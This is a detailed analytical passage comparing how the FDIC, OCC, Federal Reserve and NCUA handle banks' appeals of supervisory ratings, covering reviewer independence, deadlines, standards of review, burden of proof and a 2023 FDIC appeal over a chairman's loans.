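The new office may be no safer than the old one. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, expects in its commentary *FDIC Finalizes (Again) Its Independent Office of Supervisory Appeals* (2026) that a future board would at least have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act to abolish it. But the FDIC took the opposite view in 2022, and in 2026 it again issued its decision as a notice of guidelines. A future board might abolish the new office as Gruenberg's did the old one. Landen and Carney complained of "regulatory whiplash" and wanted Congress to set the structure by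 statute, so that it would not depend on who chairs the agency.

### Who decides now

The table compares the present office with the two bodies before it.

| | SARC, 2022–26 | First office, 2021–22 | Present office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One board member and two deputies or assistants | Three or five part-time reviewers | Three part-time reviewers |
| Required experience | None specified | Bank supervision or examination, for every reviewer | Supervision for at least one reviewer, industry for at least one |
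| Current FDIC employees | Yes | No | No |
| Current employees of other agencies | No | No | Yes, part-time |
| Ombudsman | Non-voting member from December 2022 | Could submit views | Can submit views |

"Industry experience" generally means having worked for a bank or a company that provides banking-related services or services to banks. The FDIC added this seat after commenters on the 2025 proposal asked for it. One commenter wanted the seat to require community bank experience. The FDIC preferred to keep a broad pool of candidates but will count such experience in an applicant's favour.

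Current employees of insured banks and their affiliates cannot serve. The guidelines do not expressly exclude anyone who works for a consultancy that advises banks, so the FDIC would have to address such cases through its conflict rules.

Reviewers serve fixed terms, but the guidelines do not set their length or cover renewal or removal. When the FDIC was designing the first office, one trade association suggested staggered terms with a five-year limit, and another a ban on renewal. These details matter because a reviewer who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

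The office reports directly to the Chairperson's Office, so it is separate from the divisions that examine banks but not from the head of the agency. If vacancies or absences prevent a full panel, the chairperson can let the office work with fewer than three reviewers or appoint temporary ones for up to 120 days. A temporary reviewer who has heard a case within that period can stay on to decide it. The guidelines still don't specify who selects the permanent reviewers, a question Gruenberg raised.

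The FDIC announced three reviewers in August:

- Tim Ayala was an FDIC examiner and held senior posts in Washington and four regions. He later worked for a fintech lender and became chief risk officer of Pinnacle Financial Partners, a $54 billion bank group in Tennessee.
- John Conneely has 35 years of experience in bank supervision and regulation. He started as an FDIC examiner in New York, and later ran the agency's Chicago region and its division for large and complex banks.
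- Duke Sheow was an examiner for the FDIC and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He has also been an executive at several banks and a senior managing director at the consultancy PwC.

With only three reviewers, each would have to hear every case. If one had a conflict, the chairperson might have to choose between a smaller panel and a temporary appointment, and would probably know which bank's appeal was waiting.

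Conflicts of interest seem quite likely, given these careers. Reviewers are subject to the same rules as other FDIC employees. They cannot take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. They also need the agency's permission to work on a case that affects the finances of someone in their household, or in which a close friend or business contact is a party or represents a party. When a conflict is less clear-cut, FDIC ethics officials advise reviewers on whether to step aside.

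One commenter wanted stricter rules that would make former FDIC examiners wait three years before joining the office and bar anyone from hearing an appeal from a bank they had once examined. The FDIC acknowledged that these rules might make the office somewhat more independent but rejected them because they would have made staffing harder. Instead, it will publish the reviewers' backgrounds so that a bank can see who is reviewing its appeal and object.

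### Former bankers and former examiners

The industry seat is the most disputed part of the design. Better Markets' *FDIC Proposes Changes to Process for Bank Supervisory Appeals* (2025) warned of a "potentially serious conflict of interest" if former bankers with no direct supervisory experience could decide appeals. Knowing how to run a bank is different from judging whether one meets the FDIC's standards. Former bankers may also hope to work in the industry again. The conflict rules cover a reviewer's interest in a particular case much better than a general wish to stay popular with banks.

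Supporters of the industry seat see a former banker as a counterweight to former examiners, who have loyalties too. Former examiners learned the job from the same manuals as the people they are reviewing, and sometimes from the same people. When the FDIC launched the first office, it hoped that recruits from outside would be less likely to know anyone involved in the supervisory process, according to a passage Landen and Carney quote. That is unlikely to be true of someone who used to run one of the three divisions whose decisions banks can now appeal.

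I would not expect the two biases to cancel out neatly, because a panel has three members and the third can side with either.

If a panel is biased towards the examiners, a bank that should have won its appeal keeps its rating of 3, whereas a bias towards banks gives weak ones better ratings than they deserve. Neither the examiners nor members of the public can appeal those better ratings.

For now, Better Markets' specific objection doesn't apply, since all three of the first reviewers appointed have examined banks for the FDIC. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the industry seat might prove "paradigm-shifting", but so far the people who can fill it are two former examiners who moved into banking. If anything, a bank might worry that the panel's members are too closely tied to the FDIC. But under the guidelines, a later chairperson could have panels with one former supervisor and two bankers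 who had never examined a bank. A waiting period for people coming from either supervision or banking would reduce both risks, but it would also shrink the pool of candidates.

### One appeal from start to finish

Take the community bank whose management and composite ratings fell from 2 to 3, and assume that no enforcement action is in prospect. It receives its report of examination on 4 January 2027. If everyone uses all the time available, the appeal runs like this:

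| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank asks the division director for a review | 60 days | 5 March | 60 |
| Director decides | 45 days | 19 April | 105 |
| Bank appeals to the office | 30 days | 19 May | 135 |
| Panel meets | 90 days | 17 August | 225 |
| Panel decides | 45 days | 1 October | 270 |

The 270 days include 90 for the bank and 180 for the FDIC, so a bank that files both documents immediately can still wait about six months.

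The FDIC encourages the bank to talk to the examiners and the regional office first, but these talks are optional and do not pause the 60-day period. The bank's written request must explain what it disputes, why, and how a different result would materially affect the bank. The board of directors or senior management must authorise the request, and senior management must tell the board before doing so.

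The request goes to the director of the division that made the decision, who is the examiners' superior. Banks have asked to skip this step. The FDIC has kept it because directors settle some disputes and narrow others, and because reviewing requests helps them keep standards consistent across the country. A director can pass the case straight to the office, which lets the bank skip the 30-day step. But a bank that misses the first deadline generally cannot appeal to the office.

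If the FDIC and a state regulator produced the rating together, the director must send the state regulator the bank's request and ask for its opinion. The panel's decision does not settle any remaining disagreement between the bank and the state, so our state-chartered bank could win its FDIC appeal and still be in dispute with the state regulator.

Suppose the director upholds both ratings and the bank appeals on 19 May. The ombudsman and the director then have until 18 June to send the panel their views. Either side can ask for an oral presentation, in person or remotely, at which the panel may ask questions. Each side receives what the other has submitted, and the office must also share any communications with supervisory staff about the substance of the case. The panel then decides the appeal without deferring to either side.

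In 2020 a law firm urged the FDIC to finish all but the most serious appeals within 180 days of the meeting that ends an examination. The FDIC kept the longer timetable, expecting simple cases to move faster, but let banks request expedited review. A bank that files late may lose its appeal, while the guidelines set no consequence for the FDIC if it decides late.

Examiners normally revisit a rating every year, so nine months is most of the time between examinations. By 1 October 2027 our bank would be about three months from the anniversary of its report, and the next examination might be under way before the bank had benefited much from winning. The FDIC would also have put on hold any application from the bank that depended on the disputed ratings, unless the bank had asked it to go ahead.

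Because of the same limits, the new office's first months are a poor guide to how it will behave. If an appeal reached the office on its opening day, 4 August 2026, the panel could decide it as late as 17 December without missing a deadline. Publishing the decision takes longer, because the FDIC first shows the bank the redactions it proposes.

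## Appeals at the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the credit union regulator

The FDIC is so far the only one of the four regulators to have people recruited from outside decide final appeals. The OCC's ombudsman, a single official, decides them there. The Federal Reserve uses two panels, and the NCUA has a staff committee with its governing board above it. In February 2026 the OCC proposed moving partway toward the FDIC's approach, but it does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December.

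### The OCC's current process

The OCC still works under guidance from 2013. Its "core policy" is to settle disputes informally, and the formal process is available when that fails. A bank can appeal within 60 days of receiving a written decision, either to the Deputy Comptroller in charge of the division that made the decision or directly to the ombudsman.

Suppose the community bank whose management and composite ratings fell from 2 to 3 has a national charter, so the OCC examines it. The president or chief executive must submit the appeal with the board of directors' approval. The letter must explain what the bank disputes and name the OCC standard it believes examiners misapplied, perhaps a passage on internal audit in the OCC's handbook. Within seven days, the OCC tells the bank whether it accepts the appeal. The Deputy Comptroller or ombudsman then asks the managers involved for a written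 response and decides within 45 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

A bank that starts with the Deputy Comptroller and loses has 15 days to appeal to the ombudsman, who has another 45 days to decide. If the bank received its report on 4 January 2027 and everyone used all the time available, an appeal made directly to the ombudsman would end on 19 April, and one that started with the Deputy Comptroller would end on 18 June. At the FDIC, the same appeal could last until 1 October.

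The longer route gives the bank two chances, and a Deputy Comptroller may be able to correct a plain mistake easily. But the bank would be asking the examiners' superior to overrule them. A Deputy Comptroller who took part in the decision must transfer the appeal to the ombudsman, which is a stricter rule than section 309's. But even a Deputy Comptroller who took no part in the rating manages the people who proposed it.

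Large loans shared by several banks have their own appeals procedure. A bank has 14 days to appeal the regulators' joint decision on the loan, and the examiner in charge at the bank that administers it has 10 days to comment. A panel of senior credit examiners from several agencies, none of whom voted on the original decision, then recommends an answer. The OCC normally finishes the process within 30 days of receiving the appeal. A joint panel makes sense because separate appeals at different agencies could leave the same loan with a different classification at each bank. But a bank can appeal to the OCC's ombudsman within another 30 days, which in principle brings that risk back.

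### The proposed Appeals Board

Under the OCC's 2026 proposal, a three-member Appeals Board would decide appeals instead of the ombudsman. One member would be the Chief National Bank Examiner, a senior OCC official. The Comptroller would appoint the other two from outside the agency for one year. Their experience could be from a regulator, a bank, a law firm, a consultancy or a trade group.

Bloomberg Law's *US Banks Offered New Path to Appeal OCC Supervisory Decisions* (2026) described the board as modelled on the FDIC's new office. One large difference is that the FDIC does not let its other employees serve as reviewers, while the OCC would keep a serving official on every panel. That official would know how the OCC currently supervises banks, but would also have the most reason to defend that approach.

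Much of the existing process would remain, including banks' choice of where to start an appeal and the deadlines of 60, 45 and 15 days. The Appeals Board would have its own staff, could gather further facts and would try to consult experts who had not worked on the disputed decision. It could not change OCC policy, and an OCC lawyer who had no part in the original decision would check each ruling against law and policy. If an appeal raised a new legal question, the Chief Counsel's Office would answer it. The OCC would publish the outside members' names and tell each bank who was hearing its case. It would also publish each decision with any dissent, after removing identifying details from both.

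The OCC's reason for the change is that very few banks appeal and most of those appeals fail, which may have convinced other banks that appealing is pointless. The American Bankers Association supported the reforms and called an independent process a "crucial backstop" for fair supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA supports proposed reforms to OCC appeals process* (2026).

The ban on second terms improves on the FDIC's guidelines, which leave renewal open. The OCC wants to prevent outside members from siding with the agency in the hope of reappointment. But with a term of only one year and about five appeals a year recently, a member could leave after a handful of cases. The OCC asked whether such frequent turnover would delay appeals and whether good candidates would take such a short job. It is considering terms of two to four years, staggered so that the two outside members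 do not leave at the same time.

It also hasn't decided whether the outside members should have other jobs. Its cost estimate assumes two full-time members at $365,400 each in salary and benefits, but it may make the posts part-time. It has asked whether a bank would mind a competitor's employee hearing its appeal. Most banks probably would, since the file could contain details about their borrowers and their own weaknesses. The FDIC avoids this problem by excluding current employees of insured banks.

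The proposal's main weakness is the power it would leave with the Comptroller. If one member stepped aside because of earlier involvement and the other two disagreed, the Comptroller would decide the appeal. More importantly, under the draft rule the Comptroller "may overturn any decision by the Appeals Board", with no set grounds or deadline and no requirement to give reasons. The one-year limit would remove a reason for the outside members to please the Comptroller, but that would do little to help a bank if the Comptroller can reverse a decision in its favour.

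The FDIC's board argued in 2022 that the people responsible for supervision should make the final decisions, and the same argument supports keeping this power. Requiring published reasons for any reversal would preserve that responsibility and make the power harder to abuse.

The draft's conflict rule also needs work, particularly with a serving official on the panel. The rule would bar a member who was "substantively involved" in a decision from hearing the appeal. The draft's definitions say this term covers anyone who directly approved, advised on or recommended the decision, but two later provisions describe it as having been personally consulted and having given guidance on how to resolve the issue. An official who signed off on a rating without giving guidance would meet the first description but might not meet the second.

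The OCC's proposal is not final. The agency asked for comments by 20 April 2026 on using a panel of three outsiders, using a panel with only one outsider, and keeping the ombudsman as the decision-maker. National banks will continue to appeal to the ombudsman unless the OCC adopts a final rule.

### Whether an ombudsman should decide appeals

The OCC's ombudsman has two jobs that are awkward to combine: helping banks with complaints, as section 309 requires, and ruling on appeals.

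Suppose the chief executive of our bank telephones the ombudsman before filing to ask whether an appeal is worthwhile, and mentions a third late audit that the examiners missed. An ombudsman who doesn't decide appeals could advise her to drop the challenge to the management rating and concentrate on the composite rating. An ombudsman who does decide them would have heard damaging evidence from one side in private. He couldn't easily forget it, or raise it with the examiners without breaking her confidence. A careful chief executive would therefore not tell him about the third audit, or not call at all.

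This is roughly why the OCC wants to separate the jobs. It thinks banks will be more likely to ask the ombudsman for help, and more candid when they do, if he won't be ruling on their case. He would become an "impartial liaison" between the bank and whoever hears the appeal. Thirty days after each examination, he would ask the bank how it went. He would also investigate complaints of misconduct, such as an examiner soliciting a bribe or discouraging an appeal, and look for patterns in them. An annual public report would give the number of appeals, their subjects and how long they took. The FDIC had similar concerns when it removed its own ombudsman from its appeals committee in 2004.

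A bank may also feel that it has to accept a compromise the ombudsman suggests to settle a dispute. The suggestion gives both sides a rough idea of what he thinks, and he rules on the appeal if the bank refuses.

But examiners feel that pressure too, which is the best argument for combining the jobs. They have good reason to listen to an ombudsman who can overrule them. A liaison can pass on the bank's concerns and explain the rules, but examiners can ignore the liaison and wait for an appeal, which many banks will never file.

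An ombudsman who decides appeals also learns where the agency's standards cause problems. Under the 2013 guidance, the ombudsman can report weaknesses in OCC policy to the Comptroller and recommend changes. The proposal would divide this knowledge between the Appeals Board, which would learn why particular ratings were wrong, and the ombudsman, who would hear the complaints. The annual report would combine some of what they learn.

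At five appeals a year, the salaries and benefits of the two outside members alone would cost about $146,000 per appeal. The OCC expects its changes to attract many more appeals, which would lower that figure, but for an agency with very few cases, having one official do both jobs is a reasonable way to save money.

Keeping the ombudsman separate from the appeals body still seems better for bank ratings, because a bank often needs help most before it has decided whether to appeal. Banks depend on their regulator for years, and many are nervous about complaining. Under separation, the ombudsman loses the power to force a settlement, but an appeals body that examiners take seriously can partly make up for that.

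But the OCC's plan would not fully separate the jobs. In the same document, the OCC asks whether the ombudsman should sit on the Appeals Board or break its ties. Either would bring the conflict back. He would also handle complaints about the outside members while acting as a liaison between them and the banks. Although the OCC wants to preserve complainants' confidentiality, the draft has no specific rule on what the ombudsman may repeat to the board. If our chief executive told him about the third audit, she would have to trust him not to mention it to the board.

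### The Federal Reserve's two panels

The Federal Reserve's examiners mostly work for its 12 regional Reserve Banks, which supervise banks on behalf of the Board of Governors in Washington. Staff at one Reserve Bank can therefore review the work of another, an option the OCC lacks.

The Federal Reserve did not use this option at first. Under its 1995 guidelines, the Reserve Bank that had made the decision chose the first review panel. The panel could not include anyone who had taken part in the decision or who reported to the person who made it, but its members could come from the same Reserve Bank. The second appeal went to that Reserve Bank's president, and only the third went to a governor in Washington. Banks had 30 days to file at each stage, and the first two stages allowed another 30 days for a decision, so a case could take five months to reach the governor.

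The Federal Reserve's *Internal Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Determinations* (2020), which took effect on 1 April 2020, reduced the levels of appeal from three to two. The first panel now consists of staff from other Reserve Banks, who consider the matter afresh. A bank that loses can ask for a final review, but the OCC notes in its own proposal that the final panel considers only whether the first panel's decision was reasonable.

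The difference matters a great deal for a borderline rating. Suppose the Federal Reserve supervises our bank, and the first panel agrees with the examiners that late audits justify a 3 for management. The members of the final panel should uphold the 3 if it is a reasonable reading of the evidence, even if they would have given a 2. The second appeal is more useful if the first panel made a clear error, such as misreading the rating definitions or overlooking evidence that the audits were finished on time. A bank therefore needs to make its full case in its first appeal.

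The Federal Reserve's arrangement avoids repeating the same argument and stops a second set of officials from replacing one defensible rating with another. But if the first panel does a poor job, the bank may be unable to get its decision changed. This is less worrying now that the first panel no longer comes from the Reserve Bank whose examiners it reviews.

Using examiners from elsewhere in the system is a cheap way to find reviewers who know the work and don't answer to the same local managers. They may also notice if one Reserve Bank is harsher than the rest. But they follow the same national guidance as the examiners they review, so they are unlikely to question an approach that all the Reserve Banks share. They might also go easy on colleagues who could one day review them, though there is no public evidence that this happens. The FDIC's part-time reviewers have less reason to worry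 about being reviewed in turn.

In a December 2020 letter, the Federal Reserve told its Reserve Banks that the policy covers institutions of every size. RegAlert's *Internal Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Determinations*, a summary of that letter, adds that appeals move faster when an institution is critically undercapitalised. The Federal Reserve's ombudsman handles complaints and claims of retaliation and may attend the panels' deliberations as an observer. This arrangement falls between the OCC's two models, since the ombudsman can see how a panel decides but has no vote. A bank might still hesitate to confide in an ombudsman who may attend the deliberations on its appeal.

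The Federal Reserve does not appear to have changed the policy in 2025 or 2026, and it has not followed the FDIC in recruiting outside reviewers. Like the OCC, it prefers to avoid formal appeals. The St. Louis Fed's *Appeals Process for Material Supervisory Decisions* tells banks that resolving objections informally during the examination is most effective.

### The credit union process

The NCUA adopted its present system in *Supervisory Review Committee; Procedures for Appealing Material Supervisory Determinations* (2017), which greatly widened the range of decisions that credit unions could appeal to its review committee. The range is still narrower than at the FDIC. A credit union can appeal a composite rating only if it is 3, 4 or 5, and a component rating only if it has a significant adverse effect on how the NCUA supervises the credit union.

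A credit union downgraded from 1 to 2 therefore has no appeal. This is hard to reconcile with section 309, where Congress made examination ratings appealable without excluding good ones. The loss is probably small in practice, since a 2 rarely has serious consequences. The NCUA also bars appeals over the facts behind a pending enforcement action, and it counts an action as pending once it has sent written notice that it is recommending or proposing one. The FDIC had a similar blanket rule until 2026.

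Suppose our bank were a credit union and wanted to contest its composite 3. Under the NCUA's rules, the appeal could go through four stages:

1. The credit union must first ask the office that made the decision to reconsider. It has 30 days to ask, and the office has 30 days to answer.
2. It may then ask the Director of the Office of Examination and Insurance for a review, with the same two deadlines. This stage is optional, and skipping it must not count against the credit union.
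3. It has 30 days to appeal to the Supervisory Review Committee, which normally hears both sides in person at NCUA headquarters and decides within 30 days of the hearing.
4. It has another 30 days to appeal to the NCUA Board, which takes the case only if at least one of its members agrees to within 20 days. The Board decides within 90 days of receiving the appeal, unless it holds a hearing.

If the credit union skipped the optional review and had the committee decide without a hearing, the whole process could take 240 days. The review could add as many as 60 more. The rules set no deadline for holding a hearing, so a credit union that wants to appear in person can't be sure how long it will wait. Requests for more information can also pause the deadlines.

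The NCUA's chairman selects a pool of at least eight senior agency staff for renewable two-year terms. Regional directors and certain other top officials, including board members' senior policy advisers, cannot join the pool. For each appeal, the Secretary of the Board picks three people from the pool to serve on the committee and must consider their conflicts of interest and knowledge of the subject. Nobody from the office that made the decision can take part, and if the credit union used the optional review, nobody from the Office of Examination and Insurance can either.

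As on the Federal Reserve's first panel, colleagues from other parts of the agency review the decision. But the members depend on the chairman for another term in the pool, and probably have to consider their careers at the NCUA. The OCC's proposal treats the hope of reappointment as a threat to independence even for outsiders who serve one year.

The hearing is more formal than a meeting with an ombudsman. Each side gets equal time, the credit union speaks first, and the committee may allow witnesses. The committee publishes its decisions with confidential details removed, and credit unions can cite them as precedent in later appeals. The published decisions give a credit union some idea of how the committee has treated similar disputes, which is useful because nearly everything else in the system is secret.

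The NCUA Board's role puts responsibility for appeals at the top of the agency, as the FDIC's leaders wanted to do in 2022. Any single member can take up a case or grant a hearing, so a member who distrusts the staff can make colleagues review a decision they would rather leave alone. If no member takes up the case, the committee's decision stands. But the Board is also responsible for supervising credit unions, so it is no more independent of the agency's policies than the FDIC's old committee was.

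The NCUA has an unusual rule that treats a request as denied if the office that made the decision does not reply within 30 days. The credit union can then go to the next stage. The same applies to the optional review. Officials therefore can't stall an appeal by not replying, as they might at an agency where a missed deadline has no consequence, but they can reject it without explanation by letting the deadline pass. The rule is harder to defend at the last stage, where the internal appeal ends if the Board does not respond within 90 days.

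On its web page *Supervisory Review Committee*, the NCUA still described this route in September 2026.

### How the four compare

The OCC column in this table shows the process now in use.

| | FDIC | OCC | Federal Reserve | NCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decider | Director of the responsible division | Deputy Comptroller, or the ombudsman if the bank prefers | Panel of staff from other Reserve Banks | Office that made the decision |
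| Final decider | Three reviewers at the Office of Supervisory Appeals | Ombudsman | Second panel, which checks only whether the first decision was reasonable | NCUA Board if a member takes the case; otherwise the review committee |
| Outsiders | All three reviewers | None; two of three under the proposal | First panel comes from outside the Reserve Bank concerned | None on the committee |
| Time limits | 60 days to file; 45 days for the director, then up to 135 for the office | 60 days to file; 45 days at each level | Faster if the institution is critically undercapitalised | 30 days to file; 30 days for most decisions, 90 for the Board |
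| Who authorises the appeal | Board of directors or senior management | Board of directors | See below | Board of directors, after the first stage |

The OCC has the shortest route to a final decision, mainly because a bank can skip the Deputy Comptroller's review. At the FDIC and the NCUA, a bank or credit union must normally begin with the people responsible for the decision, which adds a month or more before anyone independent sees the case. The OCC has asked whether to keep the Deputy Comptroller's review even as an option. An optional review seems better for a bank than a compulsory one or none, since the bank is in a good position to judge whether the examiners' superior is likely to listen.

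Who authorises an appeal can matter when the dispute is about management. A 3 for management is a criticism of the executives who run our bank, and they may want to spend the bank's money defending themselves. The OCC requires directors' approval to ensure that the bank's leadership supports the appeal, though it has asked whether this is still necessary. The Federal Reserve required directors' approval when it set up its process in 1995. At the FDIC, senior management can authorise an appeal, but the directors hear of it first and have a chance to object.

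## How reviewers decide: standard, burden of proof and evidence

The standard of review determines how much weight reviewers must give the examiners' judgment. The same three reviewers, reading the same file, could decide an appeal differently under different standards. Congress did not set a standard in section 309, so each agency has had to choose its own, and the OCC has never clearly done so.

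### One rating under three standards

Under de novo review, the reviewers decide the rating for themselves. The OCC's 2026 proposal defines this as considering the matter anew, "as if no decision had been rendered below". Under review for clear error, they overturn a rating only if they are firmly convinced that the examiners made a mistake. Under review for reasonableness, they uphold a rating if a sensible examiner could have given it.

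Suppose the examiners had been harsher with our community bank and cut its management rating from 2 to 4 over the late audits and the slow response to earlier criticisms. The reviewers think a 2 fits best. They are sure that a 4 is too severe, because nothing threatens the bank's survival, but they would not call a 3 a mistake. They can also see how a careful examiner, worried by the bank's rapid growth, might have ended up at 4. If they change the rating only as far as the standard allows, the bank gets three different results:

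| Standard | What the reviewers ask | Rating after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | Which rating fits the evidence best? | 2 |
| Clear error | Are we sure this rating is wrong? | 3 |
| Reasonableness | Could a sensible examiner have given it? | 4 |

These standards are rarely so distinct in real cases. Clear error and reasonableness are especially hard to tell apart, since reviewers who are sure a rating is wrong will often find it unreasonable too. De novo review differs much more from both, and that difference matters a lot for bank ratings because two neighbouring scores can often both be defended.

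At the FDIC, the division director and the appeals panel each decide without deference. The Federal Reserve's first panel does the same, but its second panel reviews only for reasonableness. The OCC's 2013 guidance does not mention a standard of review. Under the OCC's proposal, both the Deputy Comptroller and the new Appeals Board would decide de novo.

The OCC also gives the best argument against its own plan. Examiners often know more about the technical questions than the people reviewing their decisions, so a board that can overrule them without finding a clear error may introduce new mistakes. But examiners can explain their reasoning to the board, and if they do know more, the explanation should usually be convincing. Formal deference changes the result only when the explanation fails to convince the board. The exception is knowledge that is hard to put on paper, such as an examiner's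 sense, after two weeks in the building, that managers are avoiding questions.

### No deference, but the bank must prove its case

Under the 2026 guidelines, the FDIC's panel decides appeals "without deferring to the judgments of either party", wording that is new for the final level of appeal. The panel checks whether each side's position is consistent with FDIC policy, reasonable and well supported. But the guidelines put the burden of proof on the bank for every disputed matter, including whether it filed on time.

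The two rules are compatible, at least on paper. Because the panel does not defer to the examiners, their opinion that late audits deserve a 3 carries no more weight on its own than the bank's opinion that they deserve a 2. The panel has to look at the evidence for each. If it still can't choose, the bank has not met its burden of proof and the 3 stands.

How often that happens depends on how convinced the panel has to be. In most civil cases the test is the "preponderance of the evidence", meaning a claim must be more likely right than wrong. Under that test, a bank would win if the panel thought its claim 51 percent likely to be right, but lose at 50 percent. If the panel had to be 75 percent sure, banks would lose many more appeals, and the promise not to defer to examiners would help them much less.

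Two industry groups asked the FDIC to move the burden. The Bank Policy Institute and American Association of Bank Directors, in *Proposed Changes to Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (2025), argued that a bank with the burden of proof has to show that examiners are "not merely wrong, but clearly wrong". Having to make that accusation, they added, also increases a bank's fear of retribution. They wanted the FDIC to go first and show three things:

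- It had legal authority to make the determination.
- The officials who made it were acting within that authority.
- Their findings were consistent with it.

The bank could then respond. The groups also pointed out that no statute requires the bank to bear the burden of proof. Another commenter would accept that burden staying with the bank if the FDIC wrote the preponderance test into the guidelines.

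The FDIC did neither. It replied that in appeals generally, the appealing party has to establish that the decision was wrong. It declined to adopt the preponderance test but described it as "generally consistent" with how its old appeals committee, SARC, had decided cases.

The industry groups overstated the problem. A burden of proof does not by itself require a bank to show that examiners were clearly wrong, and under a preponderance test the bank would not have to. But the FDIC could have removed the doubt with one sentence, and its reply gives no clear reason for not doing so. The comparison with other appeals is also weak, because when a company appeals to a higher court, a neutral judge has normally heard the case already, and whoever brought it had to prove it. Only the examiners and their own superiors have ruled on a bank's rating before the bank reaches the panel.

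Still, the groups' alternative would not have helped our bank much. Nobody doubts that the FDIC has authority to rate a bank's management, so the agency could easily meet the initial burden, and the argument about late audits would go on as before. It would be more useful to require the examiners to produce evidence for each finding first, and then require the bank to persuade the panel that the rating is wrong.

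There is also a reason to uphold the examiners' rating when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the panel wrongly leaves our bank at 3, the bank pays higher premiums and has to delay its plans, probably until the next examination, but the insurance fund may have to pay if the panel wrongly restores a failing bank to 2.

### What the reviewers may look at

The FDIC's panel considers only facts that existed when the examiners made their decision, "even if later discovered". It ignores anything the bank has corrected since.

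So events after the examination do not count on appeal, but new evidence of earlier facts may. Suppose our bank receives its report on 4 January 2027 and finishes the overdue audits in February. Finishing them won't help its appeal, although it should help at the next examination. Then on 1 March an employee finds an email proving that the bank had finished one of the "late" audits in November. The bank can include the email in its request to the division director, which is due on 5 March. If the employee finds the email in May instead, after the director has ruled, the bank needs the panel's permission to submit it, and the director must have time to respond. The bank also can't raise an issue with the panel that it did not raise with the director.

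The time limit makes sense because without it every appeal would turn into another examination. It also protects banks, since examiners cannot defend a doubtful downgrade by pointing to losses that came later. The Bank Policy Institute and American Association of Bank Directors accepted the time limit but wanted banks to have the right to submit relevant evidence to the panel without asking permission. The FDIC answered that appeal bodies generally exclude new evidence, with limited exceptions.

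The OCC would be less strict about new evidence. Its Appeals Board would also generally keep to the facts at the time of the decision, but it could gather evidence itself and let either side add to the record. The OCC recognises that the board might then overturn examiners because of evidence they never saw, but thinks that getting the right answer about a bank's soundness is sometimes worth that. For a confidential rating with real consequences, this seems the better rule, provided the examiners get a chance to reply.

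The CLS Blue Sky Blog note advises banks to give examiners all the relevant information during the examination, because every agency restricts the record on appeal, at least in part, to what the examiners had.

The guidelines expressly deny the bank any right to demand documents from the FDIC, which in litigation is called discovery. The division director can use the examiners' working papers, but the bank sees them only if the division sends them to the panel. The bank receives the division's submissions, any communications between supervisory staff and the panel's office, and the reasons for any redactions. The ombudsman checks that both sides have this material.

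The industry groups asked for a ban on private contacts between the panel and examiners, and for disclosure of any that happened by accident. The FDIC required disclosure but did not ban the contacts. This is a reasonable compromise if staff write down what they say on the phone, but the bank cannot tell whether they do. The bank may also not see the FDIC lawyers' advice to the panel, which the agency treats as privileged, or a state regulator's views, which reach the bank only if the division includes them in its submission.

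### A misapplied policy and a bad one

The FDIC's appeals panel may not consider any part of an appeal that seeks to change FDIC policy, and it may not overturn a determination if the result would conflict with that policy. As an invented example, suppose the FDIC's examination manual gave banks 120 days to complete an internal audit. If examiners criticised a bank for taking 100 days, they would have misapplied the policy, and the panel could correct them. If the bank took 130 days and argued that 120 is unrealistic for a bank with two auditors, it would lose even if its argument were good.

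One commenter told the FDIC that this would prevent the panel from giving meaningful relief, because a policy may be out of date or examiners may apply it inconsistently. The FDIC answered that the panel is there to correct inconsistent application. The FDIC's board is responsible for updating policies, and appeals that ask for a policy change go to the chairperson's office.

This division is reasonable. Three part-time reviewers have no mandate to write rules for thousands of banks, and if they relaxed a policy for a bank that appealed, its competitors would still be following the old one. But the division leaves a bank with no remedy when the policy itself is the problem. The bank also cannot easily campaign for a change, because it is not allowed to reveal the rating that the policy produced.

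"Policy" here includes regulations, guidance, examination manuals and other written publications. Since 2021 the FDIC's regulations have recognised that guidance does not have the force of law. The industry groups therefore wanted the FDIC to rule out any determination that faults a bank for not following non-binding guidance or "supervisory expectations". The FDIC did not adopt the idea, so a manual that does not legally bind a bank can still prevent the panel from ruling in the bank's favour.

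The FDIC's Legal Division enforces these limits. Lawyers who took no part in the original decision read the panel's draft before it is issued. If they conclude the draft is contrary to law, regulation or policy, they notify the chairperson's office, and the panel must revise it. They also refer policy questions raised for the first time in an appeal to the chairperson's office.

A commenter complained that this gave the Legal Division the real final decision on appeals. The FDIC replied that the lawyers only ensure the panel follows the law and the board's policies, and do not judge the merits or exercise supervisory judgment. That distinction works when a draft contradicts a clear rule, but less well when the rule is vague, because someone has to decide what the rule means before deciding whether the panel has broken it.

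If the lawyers find an issue ineligible for appeal, the guidelines require them to tell the bank why, but there is no similar requirement when a decision is revised. A bank could therefore win in the draft, lose in the final version and never learn that the result had changed. The FDIC could fix this without weakening the lawyers' check by publishing the lawyers' reasons whenever a revision changes who wins.

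### The chairman's loans

A bank won an appeal at the FDIC in 2023 over this sort of unclear rule. Federal rules limit what a bank may lend to its executive officers, in some cases to $100,000 or less. The chairman of the board counts as an executive officer unless the board has formally excluded him from major policymaking, other than as a director, and he actually stays out of it.

In February 2020 the bank took over two lines of credit from another bank, one to its own chairman and one to a company he owned. Its board had passed the necessary resolution every year. But the chairman sat on the board's loan and investment committees, and examiners concluded that this work made him an executive officer and that the loans were therefore a violation. They relied partly on a Federal Reserve staff opinion from 1993 and an OCC letter from 1990. The bank replied that serving on board committees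 is a normal part of a director's job.

In the FDIC's *Decision of the Supervision Appeals Review Committee* in case 2023-01, the committee sided with the bank. It accepted that the definition could be read in several ways but, without definitive guidance from the agencies, followed the plain meaning of the text. It thought the chairman had been making policy only as a director. The committee also suggested that the FDIC issue clearer guidance. Igler & Pearlman (2024), the law firm that represented the bank, described it as a Florida community bank that had won a reversal of the FDIC's Atlanta office.

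The bank had advantages that are rare in a ratings appeal. Both sides agreed on the facts, so the burden of proof hardly mattered, and nobody had to judge how well the chairman did his work. The answer depended on a few words in a regulation, which a committee in Washington could interpret as well as an examiner in Atlanta.

It is less certain that the present panel could have reached the same result on its own. The Legal Division might have treated the meaning of "executive officer" as a new policy question and sent it to the chairperson's office. A board member chaired SARC, so it was better placed to settle such questions.

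### A capital figure that reviewers could test

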